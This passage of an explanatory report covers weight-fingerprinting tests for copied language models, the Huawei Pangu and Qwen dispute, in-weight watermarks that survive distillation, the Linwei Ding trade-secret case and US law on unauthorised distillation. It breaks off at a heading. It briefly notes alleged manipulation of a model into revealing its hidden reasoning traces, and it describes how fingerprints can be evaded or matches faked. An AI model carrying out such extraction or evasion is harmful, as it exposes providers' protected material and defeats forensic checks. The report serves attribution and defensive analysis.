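The test identified all 69 related pairs among the 210 formed by 21 public models with the same architecture. One of these models, Llemma, was made by training Llama 2 on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used to train Llama 2 originally. The test also confirmed that Miqu, the leaked Mistral model, is related to Llama 2.

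To check for false positives, Zhu and colleagues trained two models on the same dataset that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the data. Comparing their weights at four points in training gave p-values between 0.64 and 0.82, so shared data alone didn't produce a match.

### Permuting, pruning, splicing and merging

Someone who has copied a model's weights can permute (reorder) its hidden units. The copy still gives the same answers, but the simple test no longer works because the units are in different positions.

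Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second test. In most current models, each hidden unit has two sets of incoming weights, and anyone who shuffles the units has to move both sets together or the model breaks. The program pairs up the two models' units twice, once using each set, and checks whether the two pairings agree. Shuffling changes both pairings in the same way, so they still agree. The results are no longer exact p-values, but across 141 pairs of independent models they were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as p-values should be. The test also recognised a descendant of Llama 2 after the researchers replaced one of its layers with a wider one trained from scratch. They repeated this for each of the 32 layers.

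Copied weights can still be recognised after pruning, which removes parts of a model to make it smaller. Meta made Llama 3.2 3B by pruning Llama 3.1 8B, and the test identified which layers of the larger model remained. It also detected parts of Mistral 7B in StripedHyena-Nous-7B, which has a different architecture. Developers can also enlarge a copied model. *FNF* (2026) describes SOLAR 10.7B, whose developers expanded Mistral 7B from 32 layers to 48.

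Merging combines the weights of several models, so the result may resemble each parent only partly. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) lists problems that need more study, including merging, chance matches in large collections of models, and fine-tuning meant to hide a model's origin.

Other methods produce a similarity score instead of a p-value, and some of these scores are unreliable. *FNF* reports that CKA, a common measure of how alike two models' internal activity is, gives high scores to clearly unrelated models. *SELF* (2025) faked a match by searching for inputs that made an unrelated Alibaba model, Qwen1.5-7B, resemble Llama 2 7B under an older fingerprinting method. An accuser who can choose the inputs for such a test could therefore fabricate evidence.

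### Huawei's Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen

On 30 June 2025 Huawei published the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 72 billion parameters. In this kind of model, a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Four days later a group calling itself HonestAGI alleged that Huawei had made the model by expanding Alibaba's smaller Qwen2.5-14B and training it further.

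The group's paper, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), uses a simple statistic, the standard deviation of a model's weights, which measures how spread out they are. Each layer of a language model has four weight matrices, labelled Q, K, V and O, that control how the model relates tokens to one another. Yoon and colleagues calculated the standard deviation for each matrix in every layer, which gave four curves per model, each running from the first layer to the last. They put the curves on a common scale and calculated the correlation between Pangu's and Qwen's.

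The correlations were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, an average of 0.927. Among the 12 models compared, most other pairs scored between 0.3 and 0.7. The curves also stayed similar when Alibaba turned its own Qwen-1.8B into a mixture-of-experts model, a documented case of the alleged process.

However, the statistic reduces millions of weights to one number per matrix. Two models could have curves of the same shape without sharing any weights, for instance because their developers chose similar starting values and training settings. Yoon and colleagues' figures suggest this can happen, since correlations within the Qwen family ranged from 0.4 to 0.9. If common training practices can produce a correlation of 0.9 within one company, a model from another company that closely followed Alibaba's published methods might come close to that.

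Commenters in China also objected that standard deviations aren't enough to establish copying, according to *Huawei Denies Plagiarism in Pangu AI Model After Allegations of Copying Alibaba's* (zhangxinyue, 2025). *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2025) later reported that the standard-deviation method classified 99.6% of cases correctly on a benchmark of models with known histories. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unrelated pairs, it found 99.2% of the related ones. But Yoon and colleagues compared Pangu with 11 other models, and with a 1% false-positive rate and independent errors, the chance of at least one false match in 11 comparisons is about 10%.

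Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the allegation on 5 July. According to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025), the lab said it had trained Pangu independently and not started from another company's model. HonestAGI had also found a 2024 copyright notice from Alibaba's Qwen team in Huawei's code. Huawei replied that it follows open-source licences and marks the code it reuses. The notice shows that Huawei used some of the Qwen team's code, which is common practice, but not that it copied the model's weights, which are stored in separate files.

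HonestAGI's analysis then disappeared from GitHub. A version that sweetsky123 re-uploaded in *LLM-Fingerprint* also compares other parts of the two models, which look alike too. One of these parts, a set of added constants called biases, was distinctive of early Qwen models. Its presence in Pangu suggests that Huawei followed Qwen's design, while the similar curves for the biases are further evidence of copied weights. The page also mentions supposed whistleblowers from Huawei's team, with a note that their identities couldn't be confirmed.

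The correlation is a good reason to suspect copying but doesn't prove it. Both companies have published their weights, so anyone can run a stronger test that compares individual units.

### Llama3-V, Yi and the meaning of a match

In 2024, a group of Stanford students released Llama3-V, a model that could interpret images. It turned out to be a repackaged version of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, a Chinese model. One test examined the model's answers instead of its weights. Zhang and Goldstein describe how investigators showed the model rare ancient Chinese inscriptions and asked for the modern characters. A model that had never trained on such inscriptions would have little chance of answering correctly, so correct answers pointed to MiniCPM. A test like this is strong when the training material is private, because another developer could also have trained on public material.

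In 2023, critics accused the Chinese company 01.AI of borrowing the architecture of Meta's Llama for its model Yi-34B, according to zhangxinyue. Borrowing an architecture is different from copying weights, because a developer can train new weights from scratch in the same architecture. Zhu and colleagues' test can distinguish the two. All 21 models in their experiment had the Llama architecture but came from six separate training runs, and the test didn't identify models from different runs as related.

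Even when the weights do match, the developer may have done nothing wrong.

| Situation | Expected result of a weight test | What else an examiner needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Shared architecture only | Independent | Whether the developer also copied code |
| Licensed reuse | Related | Whether the developer met the licence's conditions |
| Reuse without credit | Related | What the licence requires and what the developer told the public |
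| Theft | Related | How the developer got the file |

Alibaba released Qwen2.5-14B under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows others to modify it and sell the result if they keep the required notices. If Huawei did start from Qwen, the main complaint would be that it hid this and falsely claimed to have trained Pangu from scratch. Theft would be a more plausible charge if the unreleased weights of a model such as Claude turned up in someone else's product.

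### When only the answers are available

A company that stole weights could keep them on its own servers and sell access through an API. An examiner would then have to infer the model's origin from its answers, which is much harder than comparing the weights directly.

Similarity between two models' outputs is a poor guide to whether one was copied from the other. Zhu and colleagues measured how far various models' next-token probabilities were from Llama 2's. CodeLlama, which Meta made by training Llama 2 further, differed more from Llama 2 than two models with independent origins did. Conversely, Zhang and Goldstein cite research in which models of different origin gave nearly identical answers to many open-ended prompts.

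Questions with unusual answers work better, as in the Llama3-V case. The secret passphrase that Banerjee suggests would work the same way. *DistDNA* (2026), which identifies models from their ordinary answers, warns that similar responses can't establish that someone copied weights. A false accusation is especially likely when the model the suspect was really built from isn't among those being compared. A match could still justify asking the company to let an examiner see its weights.

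If the company never offers the model to outsiders, they can't query it. They might still come across text it has generated, and a watermark could help identify the text's source.

### A watermark inside the weights

The provider's servers add the antidistillation fingerprints that Xu and colleagues tested, so someone who steals the weights can avoid them by running the model with different software. *WoE Wrote It?* (te Lintelo, Wu and Picek, 2026) describes a way to put the mark into the weights themselves, using the structure of mixture-of-experts models.

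A secret number, the seed, determines three experts in the later layers of the model and a green list of tokens, which here is a random quarter of the vocabulary. The developer trains only these three experts, so that green tokens become slightly more likely whenever the router sends a token to one of them.

To test a text, the developer runs it through its own copy of the marked model and notes where the secret experts were active. It counts the green tokens that follow and compares the number with what the unmarked model would have produced:

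Z = (H − Σμₜ) / √(Σμₜ(1 − μₜ)),

where H is the number of green tokens and μₜ is the probability that the unmarked model gave to the green list at position t. Suppose the experts were active at 100 positions and μₜ was 0.25 at each. The unmarked model would produce 25 green tokens on average, with a standard deviation of about 4.3. If the text has 40, Z is about 3.5.

The threshold for Z matters as much as the formula. Te Lintelo and colleagues set it using four kinds of innocent text, written by the unmarked model, by people, by an unrelated model and by an innocently fine-tuned version of the unmarked model. For each kind, they found the score that 99% of texts fell below, and used the highest of the four as the threshold. When they set the threshold with only the unmarked model's text, one detector wrongly flagged 4.7% of human writing. With all four kinds, the average false-positive rates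 on new texts were between 0.4% and 1.3%.

Across eight models, the method detected 92.5% of marked texts of about 300 tokens, but only about half from their first 100 tokens.

The mark also survived distillation. Te Lintelo and colleagues had two marked models write 40,000 passages each, then trained a student model on each set. Both students were ordinary Llama models, which have no experts. The detector flagged 79% of one student's texts and 81% of the other's. It flagged only 1.4% and 1.3% of the texts from control students trained on passages from the unmarked versions, which shows that it was responding to the mark and not to distillation in general.

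Testing many texts from one service makes the result much clearer. Out of 100 texts, the detector would flag about one from an unmarked student and about 80 from a marked student. The false alarm rate can rise under unusual conditions. When unmarked models always chose their most probable token, the detector flagged up to 5.5% of their texts.

The mark reduced average accuracy on five benchmarks by 0.4 percentage points, but by 1.8 points on a programming test, which might matter to a company that sells coding tools. The models' text also became 14% less predictable by a standard measure, which suggests somewhat lower quality. A thousand steps of further training on ordinary text cut detection to between 60% and 66% in the two models tested. When another model paraphrased the texts, detection fell to 35% for one model and 57% for the other. The largest model in the study had 141 billion parameters,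 so the loss of quality may differ in the leading companies' models. The developer also has to add the mark before a theft and keep the unmarked version secret, because a thief with both could compare them and find the three experts.

Even a clear detection wouldn't prove that anyone stole weights. If a provider sells answers from the marked model, a model that a rival distils from those answers will probably pick up the mark too. The provider could reduce this problem by marking the model that serves customers with one seed and its stored copies with another. If the stored copies' mark then appeared in a rival's text, it would point to a stolen file.

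### What a credible examination would need

Whoever runs the test needs both sets of weights. If the accused company's weights are public, the accuser can run the test alone, but nobody else can check the result if the accuser's weights are private. The two companies could instead give a neutral examiner confidential access to both sets and let the examiner publish only the method and the result.

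The examiner also has to establish which model came first. A dishonest accuser could download a rival's public model, train it a little further and present the result as its own earlier work. The test would correctly find that the two models are related, and the accuser would look like the victim. A developer can guard against this by depositing a hash of its weights with a third party when training ends. The hash is a short code calculated from the file. It reveals nothing useful about the weights but proves later that the file existed on that date.

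Control models should include known descendants of the accuser's model and, more importantly, unrelated models that resemble it in design and training. In the Pangu case, the best controls would be models that other companies had trained from scratch using Qwen's architecture and similar settings. The examiner, not the accuser, should choose any inputs for the test, because *SELF* showed how easy it is to produce a false match.

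Before seeing any results, the examiner should fix the statistic, the threshold and the number of comparisons, and publish the error rates on the controls. This matters more for a correlation of 0.927, where an accuser could try several statistics and report the most striking one, than for an independence test with a p-value below 10⁻³⁰⁷. *DistDNA* also calls for a way to contest the finding, so the accused company should get the code and be able to repeat the test.

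Training records can provide evidence of a model's origin that the final weights can't. A company that trained its model from scratch will normally have saved versions from the first days, when the weights were still close to random. An examiner could check whether these early versions are unrelated to the accuser's model, then rerun a short stretch of training to see whether one saved version leads to the next. If Huawei has kept such versions of Pangu, it could use them to refute HonestAGI's claim far more convincingly than its press statement did.

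## What have courts decided, and which laws apply?

No court is publicly known to have ruled on the distillation allegations. The most detailed American ruling on AI secrets taken for use in China concerns Linwei Ding, a Google engineer who copied confidential documents about chips and data centres. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of theft of trade secrets and economic espionage. In August the judge upheld the theft convictions but threw out the espionage convictions.

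### What Ding took and how Google found out

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on software for its supercomputing data centres. According to the indictment, summarised in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, he made his first upload to a personal cloud account on 21 May 2022. About three weeks later, an early-stage Chinese technology company offered to make him its chief technology officer. He spent that winter in China, where he joined meetings to raise money for the company. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, and was running it while Google still employed him.

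The documents described the machines that train Google's models. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* lists details of Google's Tensor Processing Unit chips, its graphics processor systems, a network card that moves data between machines, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, but does not list any model weights.

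The published counts of what Ding took differ. The figure was more than 500 files in the indictment and more than 2,000 pages in the department's statement after the trial. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* gives the government's total as 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages. The largest figure probably covers everything he copied, including material that was confidential but not a trade secret.

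Prosecutors said that Ding hid the copying from Google's monitoring software and got a colleague to make it look as if he was at the office when he was in China. In December 2023 he told company investigators that he had kept nothing proprietary, and signed an affidavit about deleting files, according to Tech Newsday's *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for China-linked startups*. Days later Google learned that he had appeared in public in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. It then locked his devices and reviewed its security logs, 19 months after the first upload. If he had not appeared there, Google might have taken much longer to discover what he had copied.

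A grand jury indicted him in March 2024 on four counts of theft of trade secrets. In February 2025 prosecutors expanded the case to seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National in Relation to Alleged Plan*. They charged one count of each crime for each category of trade secret.

### Theft of trade secrets and economic espionage

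Both offences come from the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, and both require the prosecution to prove that the accused knowingly took a trade secret. They differ mainly in what the prosecution must prove about the accused's purpose.

| | Theft of trade secrets (section 1832) | Economic espionage (section 1831) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is meant to benefit | Anyone other than the owner | A foreign government, or a body or agent of one |
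| State of mind | Intends that benefit, and intends or knows that the owner will suffer harm | Intends or knows that the offence will benefit that government, body or agent |
| Maximum per count for a person | 10 years in prison and a $250,000 fine | 15 years in prison and a $5 million fine |

A private Chinese company counts as a body of the Chinese government only if the government substantially owns, controls or sponsors it. An engineer who takes secrets to make money through a start-up in Shanghai therefore commits theft of trade secrets. The theft becomes economic espionage if he also intends the state to benefit or knows that it will.

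Neither offence requires the secrets to reach anyone. The Wire China reported that prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had forwarded them to anybody. His lawyers said he had copied personal notes to help him remember his work, and that he was following a common path for Silicon Valley engineers who plan to start a company.

Prosecutors had evidence that Ding hoped to work with the Chinese state. In late 2023 he applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai and wrote that he planned to "help China to have computing power infrastructure capabilities" that matched the international level. The Justice Department also said he meant to help two state-controlled entities develop a supercomputer and custom chips. The jury found him guilty on all 14 counts after three hours, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026).

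Judge Vince Chhabria was troubled that Ding had finished uploading the files by spring 2023, while the evidence of his dealings with state bodies dated from that autumn. At a hearing on whether to overturn the verdict, Chhabria called it a "real stretch" to conclude that Ding already had the required intent when he took the files.

Prosecutors responded, according to Courthouse News, that jurors could reasonably infer a plan to work with the state from as early as May 2022. Chhabria doubted that any reasonable juror could infer this beyond a reasonable doubt. Prosecutors also argued that the crime had continued until December 2023, when Ding downloaded the same files to his own laptop. By then there was evidence of intent. But Chhabria said the government had never presented the download to the jury as a theft, and Ding's lawyer said prosecutors could have solved the problem with "a few sentences"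 at trial.

On 29 June, Chhabria refused to order an acquittal or a new trial but left the question of intent for later, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that when he decided that question on 20 August, he found too little evidence that Ding intended or knew his conduct would benefit China's government. He described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

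The espionage charges didn't require prosecutors to prove that Ding was working for China, although The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* explains the outcome by saying they never proved this. Before the trial, Chhabria himself ruled that a foreign government need not have sponsored or coordinated the theft, Courthouse News reported. Prosecutors only had to show what Ding intended or knew at the time of the theft. They might have kept the espionage convictions if they had argued at trial that the December download was itself a theft.

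Chhabria had been sceptical for more than a year, though. In April 2025 he said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors wouldn't have brought the case over another country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. That June he let the espionage counts go to trial but wrote that the claim that Ding wanted to benefit China as well as himself "seems dubious", Law360 reported.

The Justice Department is appealing, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). It can appeal because the jury had already convicted Ding, which means the appeals court could restore the verdict without a second trial. That court will decide for itself whether any rational jury could have found the required intent, reading the evidence in the prosecution's favour. Ding is appealing against his theft convictions, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer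 Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports that Chhabria sentenced Ding on 1 September to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release, nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine. In theft cases, the sentence recommended by federal guidelines depends heavily on financial loss, and the defence argued that Google had suffered none. MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026) says Ding's lawyers also cited the judge's finding that he never used the documents to build a product. They had asked for three months of home confinement.

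### Sanctions on his company and its investors

On 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and four related Chinese entities. It used the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, a 2022 law that lets the executive branch punish foreign companies for significant theft of trade secrets without first proving a case in court. The government had first used the law that February, according to *What Every Multinational Should Know About … The First Use of Economic Sanctions*, a note by the law firm Foley. According to the same note, lawsuits and prosecutions often fall short when the people responsible are abroad.

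The largest target was MiraclePlus, a Beijing investment firm and start-up programme that gave Zhisuan seed money in return for a stake. IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026) lists the other three targets as two funds that MiraclePlus manages and a company that one of those funds owns. The sanctions freeze any property the funds have under US jurisdiction, ban most transactions with them and stop Americans from making significant investments in them, according to *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026) from OFAC, the Treasury's sanctions office.

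The State Department said that Zhisuan had "knowingly engaged in, or benefitted from" significant theft on or after 5 January 2023. Ding made many of his uploads before that date, but the last months of copying and the December download came after it. Zhisuan built nothing from the documents, but it may have benefited because Ding raised money by promising to replicate Google's platform. The public case against MiraclePlus is weaker because the published reasons don't show that it knew about the copied files, and an investor who hears such a promise might assume that the founder is relying on his experience.

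China's Ministry of Commerce called the sanctions "egregious" and promised "necessary measures", without specifying any. It said China's achievements in AI had nothing to do with stealing trade secrets.

### Other cases

Prosecutors can more easily prove a state link when the buyer is state-owned. In 2014 a California jury convicted Walter Liew, an engineer, of economic espionage for selling DuPont's method of making a white pigment to companies in the Chinese state-owned Pangang Group. Yanjun Xu, the defendant in the aviation-secrets case, was a Chinese intelligence officer. Ding had no state customer or employer at the time of his uploads.

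Even a state-owned defendant can be hard to bring to judgment. On 13 July 2026 the Justice Department dropped its 15-year-old case against Pangang itself, according to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*. The department dismissed the charges with prejudice, so it can't bring them again.

A theft conviction alone can lead to a much longer sentence than Ding's. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Bay Area Man Sentenced to Nearly 4 Years in Prison* describes Chenguang Gong, an engineer who received 46 months for stealing trade secrets about detecting missile launches. One obvious difference is the military importance of the technology in Gong's case.

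Some insiders accused of taking technology are not Chinese. The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli citizen sentenced after pleading guilty in US trade secret case* reports on an Israeli in Arizona who admitted conspiring to steal semiconductor designs and was sentenced to time served. The OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recorder is a Saudi national. The charge is unproven, the reports don't establish whom the recording was for, and his nationality isn't evidence of that.

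### The cost of suspecting the wrong people

In 2018 the Justice Department began the China Initiative, a programme to pursue economic espionage and related crimes. In several of its cases, prosecutors accused university scientists of failing to disclose ties to China but did not accuse them of stealing technology.

Prosecutors charged Anming Hu, a professor at the University of Tennessee, with fraud and false statements, alleging that he had hidden work for a Chinese university from NASA. The jury couldn't agree, and in September 2021 the judge acquitted him on every charge, in an order reproduced in LexisNexis' *Prof. Anming Hu Acquitted* (2021). By then Hu had lost his job and spent more than a year under house arrest. The university later reinstated him. Prosecutors charged Gang Chen of MIT in January 2021 and dropped the case a year later. The Justice Department ended the programme behind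 these cases, the China Initiative, in February 2022, acknowledging that it had created a perception of bias.

Espionage is rare among employees, so even an accurate screening method mostly flags innocent people. Suppose two of a hypothetical company's 2,000 employees are copying secrets. A method that catches 90% of such people and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag about 20 innocent employees and, on average, 1.8 guilty ones, so each flagged person would have about an 8% chance of being guilty. The same problem arises whenever guilt is this rare. If the method also counts Chinese birth as suspicious, the false accusations will fall mostly on employees born in China.

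Wrongly suspecting researchers can also cause the loss of know-how that companies want to prevent. American AI companies employ many researchers born in China. One who leaves because colleagues treat them as a spy can take years of experience to a Chinese competitor without copying any files. That is a strong reason to base suspicion on what people do, such as Ding's transfers and undisclosed second job, rather than where they come from.

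### Is unauthorised distillation unlawful?

No American law prohibits distillation as such. A developer's legal risk depends mostly on how it got the other model's answers. If it pays for an account in its own name and trains a competing model on the answers, it has probably only broken a contract. If it uses stolen API keys or payment cards, it or its supplier has probably committed a crime, whatever it does with the answers.

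#### Contract

The provider's simplest claim is that the developer broke the service's terms by training a competing model, reselling access or using the service from a banned region. Courts generally enforce such terms between businesses. To prove that the developer trained a competing model, the provider needs evidence of the training, but it could prove the use of a false name or prohibited resale from its own records.

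The first difficulty is finding a party to the contract. When a developer uses a proxy reseller, the reseller has accepted the provider's terms, but the developer may not have. A company that bought old transcripts may never have had an agreement with the provider.

Federal copyright law can also block some contract claims. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a federal judge in California rejected claims over the copying of public posts from X, partly because X was using its terms to create rights that copyright law doesn't give it. A distiller could raise the same defence, since providers assign their rights in the answers to their customers. The comparison isn't exact, because anyone could see the posts on X, while Anthropic sells Claude's answers to customers who have accepted its terms.

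#### Trade-secret law

A trade-secret claim could bring larger damages, but the provider must identify a secret. Someone who distills a model never receives its weights, and the answers they do receive can hardly be secret when any customer can buy them. Under the federal statute, reverse engineering (studying a product to work out how it functions) is also not an improper way of acquiring a secret.

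Providers have two better arguments. One is that a large enough collection of answers reveals something that no single answer does. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a federal appeals court accepted that using a program to copy millions of publicly available insurance quotes could be misappropriation, even though no single quote was secret. The other is that providers hide their models' reasoning traces, so a developer that manipulates a model into revealing them, as OpenAI alleges people associated with Moonshot did, is closer to taking a secret than one that saves ordinary answers. The statute also lists misrepresentation among the improper means of acquiring a secret, which could cover the use of fake identities.

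A 2026 ruling makes trade secret claims harder to prove in California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, overturned a $40 million verdict for the technology company Comet. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Erases Comet's $40M Trade Secret Verdict*, the jury was wrongly told that the defendant had to prove that Comet's claimed secrets could have been lawfully discovered or reverse-engineered. An AI company suing a distiller should therefore expect to have to show why people couldn't readily learn the same thing by using its model lawfully.

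#### Computer-fraud law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation or going beyond authorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that someone who is allowed to open a file doesn't violate the Act by using it for a forbidden purpose. By that reasoning, a customer with a valid account doesn't violate the Act by training a competing model on the original model's answers. But the court left open whether contract terms alone can make access unauthorised.

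The claim is stronger against people who come back after a ban. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit found a company liable because it kept accessing Facebook after Facebook sent it a letter telling it to stop and tried to block it. Many of the accused Chinese developers allegedly used thousands of replacement accounts. A provider that had told a named developer to stop would have a better case than one that had only closed anonymous accounts.

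A provider has the strongest case when someone uses stolen API keys, because that person never had permission. In December 2024, Microsoft sued people who had used stolen keys to access its Azure OpenAI service. It accused them of producing harmful images, not of distillation, but a provider could sue a reseller in the same way. The provider might still have trouble proving that a developer who bought access from the reseller knew about the stolen keys.

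#### Copyright

Copyright is probably the weakest claim. American copyright law requires a human author, so text that Claude writes by itself has no copyright. If anyone contributed enough to an answer to own copyright in it, it is more likely to be the customer than Anthropic. Copyright also doesn't cover the skills another model learns from the answers, because it protects particular expression, not ideas or methods. A provider would have a better claim if someone copied software its employees wrote.

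#### Remedies and reach into China

| Law | Likely remedy | Reach into China |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Closed accounts, damages, possibly an order against further use | Chinese courts have enforced few American judgments, but China has joined the treaty on enforcing foreign arbitration awards |
| Trade secrets | An order against use, damages based on the developer's gains, prosecution | The statute covers conduct abroad if the offender did part of it in the United States |
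| Computer fraud | The cost of investigating and repairing the damage, prosecution | The statute covers American computers that someone attacks from abroad, but China has no extradition treaty with the United States |
| Copyright | Probably none for ordinary answers | Chinese law governs copying and training that take place in China |

In 2024 a federal appeals court upheld Motorola's right under the trade-secret statute to recover profits that Hytera, a Chinese radio maker, had earned worldwide from products built with Motorola's secrets. The statute covered foreign sales because Hytera had promoted the products at American trade shows. A company that distills a model by sending requests to servers in the United States might also have done enough there for the statute to apply, though collecting the money would be much easier if the company had American assets or customers.

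An American provider could instead sue in China. China's unfair-competition law, revised in 2025, prohibits businesses from using fraud or evading technical protections to obtain data that another business lawfully holds. A court would have to decide whether a model's answers count as such data. Anthropic, which doesn't sell Claude in China, might also struggle to show what business it had lost.

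### Why there are no lawsuits yet

As of 5 December 2026, no American AI company was publicly known to have sued an accused Chinese developer over distillation. The legal obstacles are one likely reason. Another is that a defendant could demand the account records behind the accusation and question how the provider attributed the traffic and trained its own models. The provider might have to reveal so much about its detection methods that the damages it could hope to recover would not justify suing.

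A lawsuit could still do more than another blog post to answer the question that outsiders can't settle. A judge could give the accused developer's lawyers and experts confidential access to the logs and order the developer to produce its training records. The developer might ignore the order, but a company that wants to sell its models in the United States would have a reason to appear in court.

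### The accusers' own training data

A company sued for distilling an American model would probably not win by arguing that American companies also trained on other people's work without permission. Judges can refuse some remedies to a party with "unclean hands", but the misconduct normally has to relate to the dispute before them, and downloading novels to train a model is unrelated to a dispute over fake Claude accounts.

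The objection is much stronger as an argument about fairness. AI companies say that a model trained on published text learns from it and doesn't merely copy it. A student model trained on Claude's answers learns from text in the same way. It is hard to see why training on published text without the author's permission should be acceptable if training on Claude's answers is theft.

The companies can reply that they object to false identities and broken contracts, not to learning from text. This is a good answer where the text they used was freely available, but a poor one for pirated books, which led to Anthropic's copyright settlement, or for websites whose terms forbid automated copying. They can also argue that a distilled model competes directly with the model it was trained to imitate. Many authors and publishers make the same complaint about chatbots, and American courts haven't settled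 when training on copyrighted work without permission is fair use.

The objection is therefore a good reason to oppose a new legal right to control what others learn from a model's answers, unless authors get a similar right over what models learn from their books. It shouldn't stop anyone from prosecuting a reseller that pays with stolen cards.

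## How much of China's progress comes from copying?

No published study measures how much weaker Chinese models would be without unauthorised distillation. Distillation probably helps with particular skills, such as coding, and partly makes up for Chinese developers' shortage of chips. The evidence doesn't support the stronger American claim that distillation is the main reason Chinese models have come so close to American ones.

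### Who believes what

A US official told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason the gap between US and Chinese AI has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, calling distillation one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design, according to AsiaOne. All three sources were anonymous, so readers can't judge what evidence they had seen. In February, Anthropic made a weaker claim than the US official, writing that the Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models.

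Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who heads a Georgetown University research centre on technology and security, is closer to the two dissenters. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026) said that distillation clearly helps Chinese developers but is unlikely to be the main factor in their progress, let alone the only one. She also said that public information doesn't show how large its role is.

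Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects and helped build the open American model Olmo 3, doubts that distillation is crucial even to the post-training of Chinese models. He considers the number of exchanges a crude measure, because working out how to use a teacher model's answers is itself a research problem. But he was writing in February, and the largest campaign Anthropic reported in September was more than ten times the size of the largest one alleged by then.

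Part of the disagreement is about what "main reason" means. Suppose a model would score 50 on a test with neither answers from American models to train on nor a strong engineering team, 55 with only the answers, 60 with only the team, and 80 with both. Taking the answers away from the finished model lowers its score by 20 points, but giving them to the weak team raises its model's score by only 5. Both figures are correct, so there is no single percentage of China's progress that comes from distillation. The official's claim makes most sense as a claim about what would have happened without distillation.

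Distillation is also only one way to benefit from American technology. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) lists it alongside smuggled chips, purchased training environments, espionage, researchers who return to China and the use of American models as research tools. Chinese developers could therefore depend heavily on the United States even if distillation mattered little, although tilmanr and Schaeffer call its influence "plausibly significant".

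### The timing of the catch-up

If distillation was the main reason the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed, most of the narrowing should have happened while distillation was going on. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, the online companion to an October 2026 report by a Washington think tank, allows a rough check using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into one score. The best American model led the best Chinese one by about 26 points in September 2023 and by about 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. By November 2025 the lead had grown to about 9 points.

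US agencies date the campaigns from "at least late 2024". Most of the narrowing on this index happened in the roughly 15 months before then, and the gap grew again during 2025, when the agencies say several more companies began distilling. This timing counts against the official's claim.

This doesn't refute the official's claim, however. Chinese developers may have distilled American models earlier without anyone noticing, and R1 could have benefited from a campaign in the last months of 2024. Without distillation, the American lead might also have grown more in 2025. A later SCSP comparison puts Claude Fable 5 at 163 and Kimi K3 at 158, a gap of 5 points. This second narrowing coincided with the much larger campaigns that Anthropic alleges for 2026, which fits the official's claim better.

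SCSP estimated the older values by eye from a chart, so small differences mean little. It also warns that "convergence does not establish causation" and that benchmark results can't separate Chinese engineering gains from gains due to distillation.

### How much text is 16 million exchanges?

If each of the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February allegations contained 2,000 tokens, they would add up to 32 billion tokens. DeepSeek pretrained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, and some developers now use tens of trillions. The exchanges would equal 0.16% of a 20-trillion-token corpus.

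The result depends heavily on the assumed length of each exchange. Lambert assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, which is plausible for coding agents because their requests often include files and earlier steps. The table applies both assumptions to the February total and to the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic later attributed to Alibaba. The percentages are shares of a 20-trillion-token corpus.

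| Exchanges | At 2,000 tokens each | At 10,000 | At 25,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 million | 32 billion (0.16%) | 160 billion (0.8%) | 400 billion (2%) |
| 151 million | 302 billion (1.5%) | 1.5 trillion (8%) | 3.8 trillion (19%) |

The larger figures probably overstate the amount of useful text. A coding agent usually sends the earlier conversation again with each request, so the same passages appear many times. Developers also throw away bad answers. But Anthropic can count only the exchanges with Claude that it noticed.

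### Why a small share can still matter

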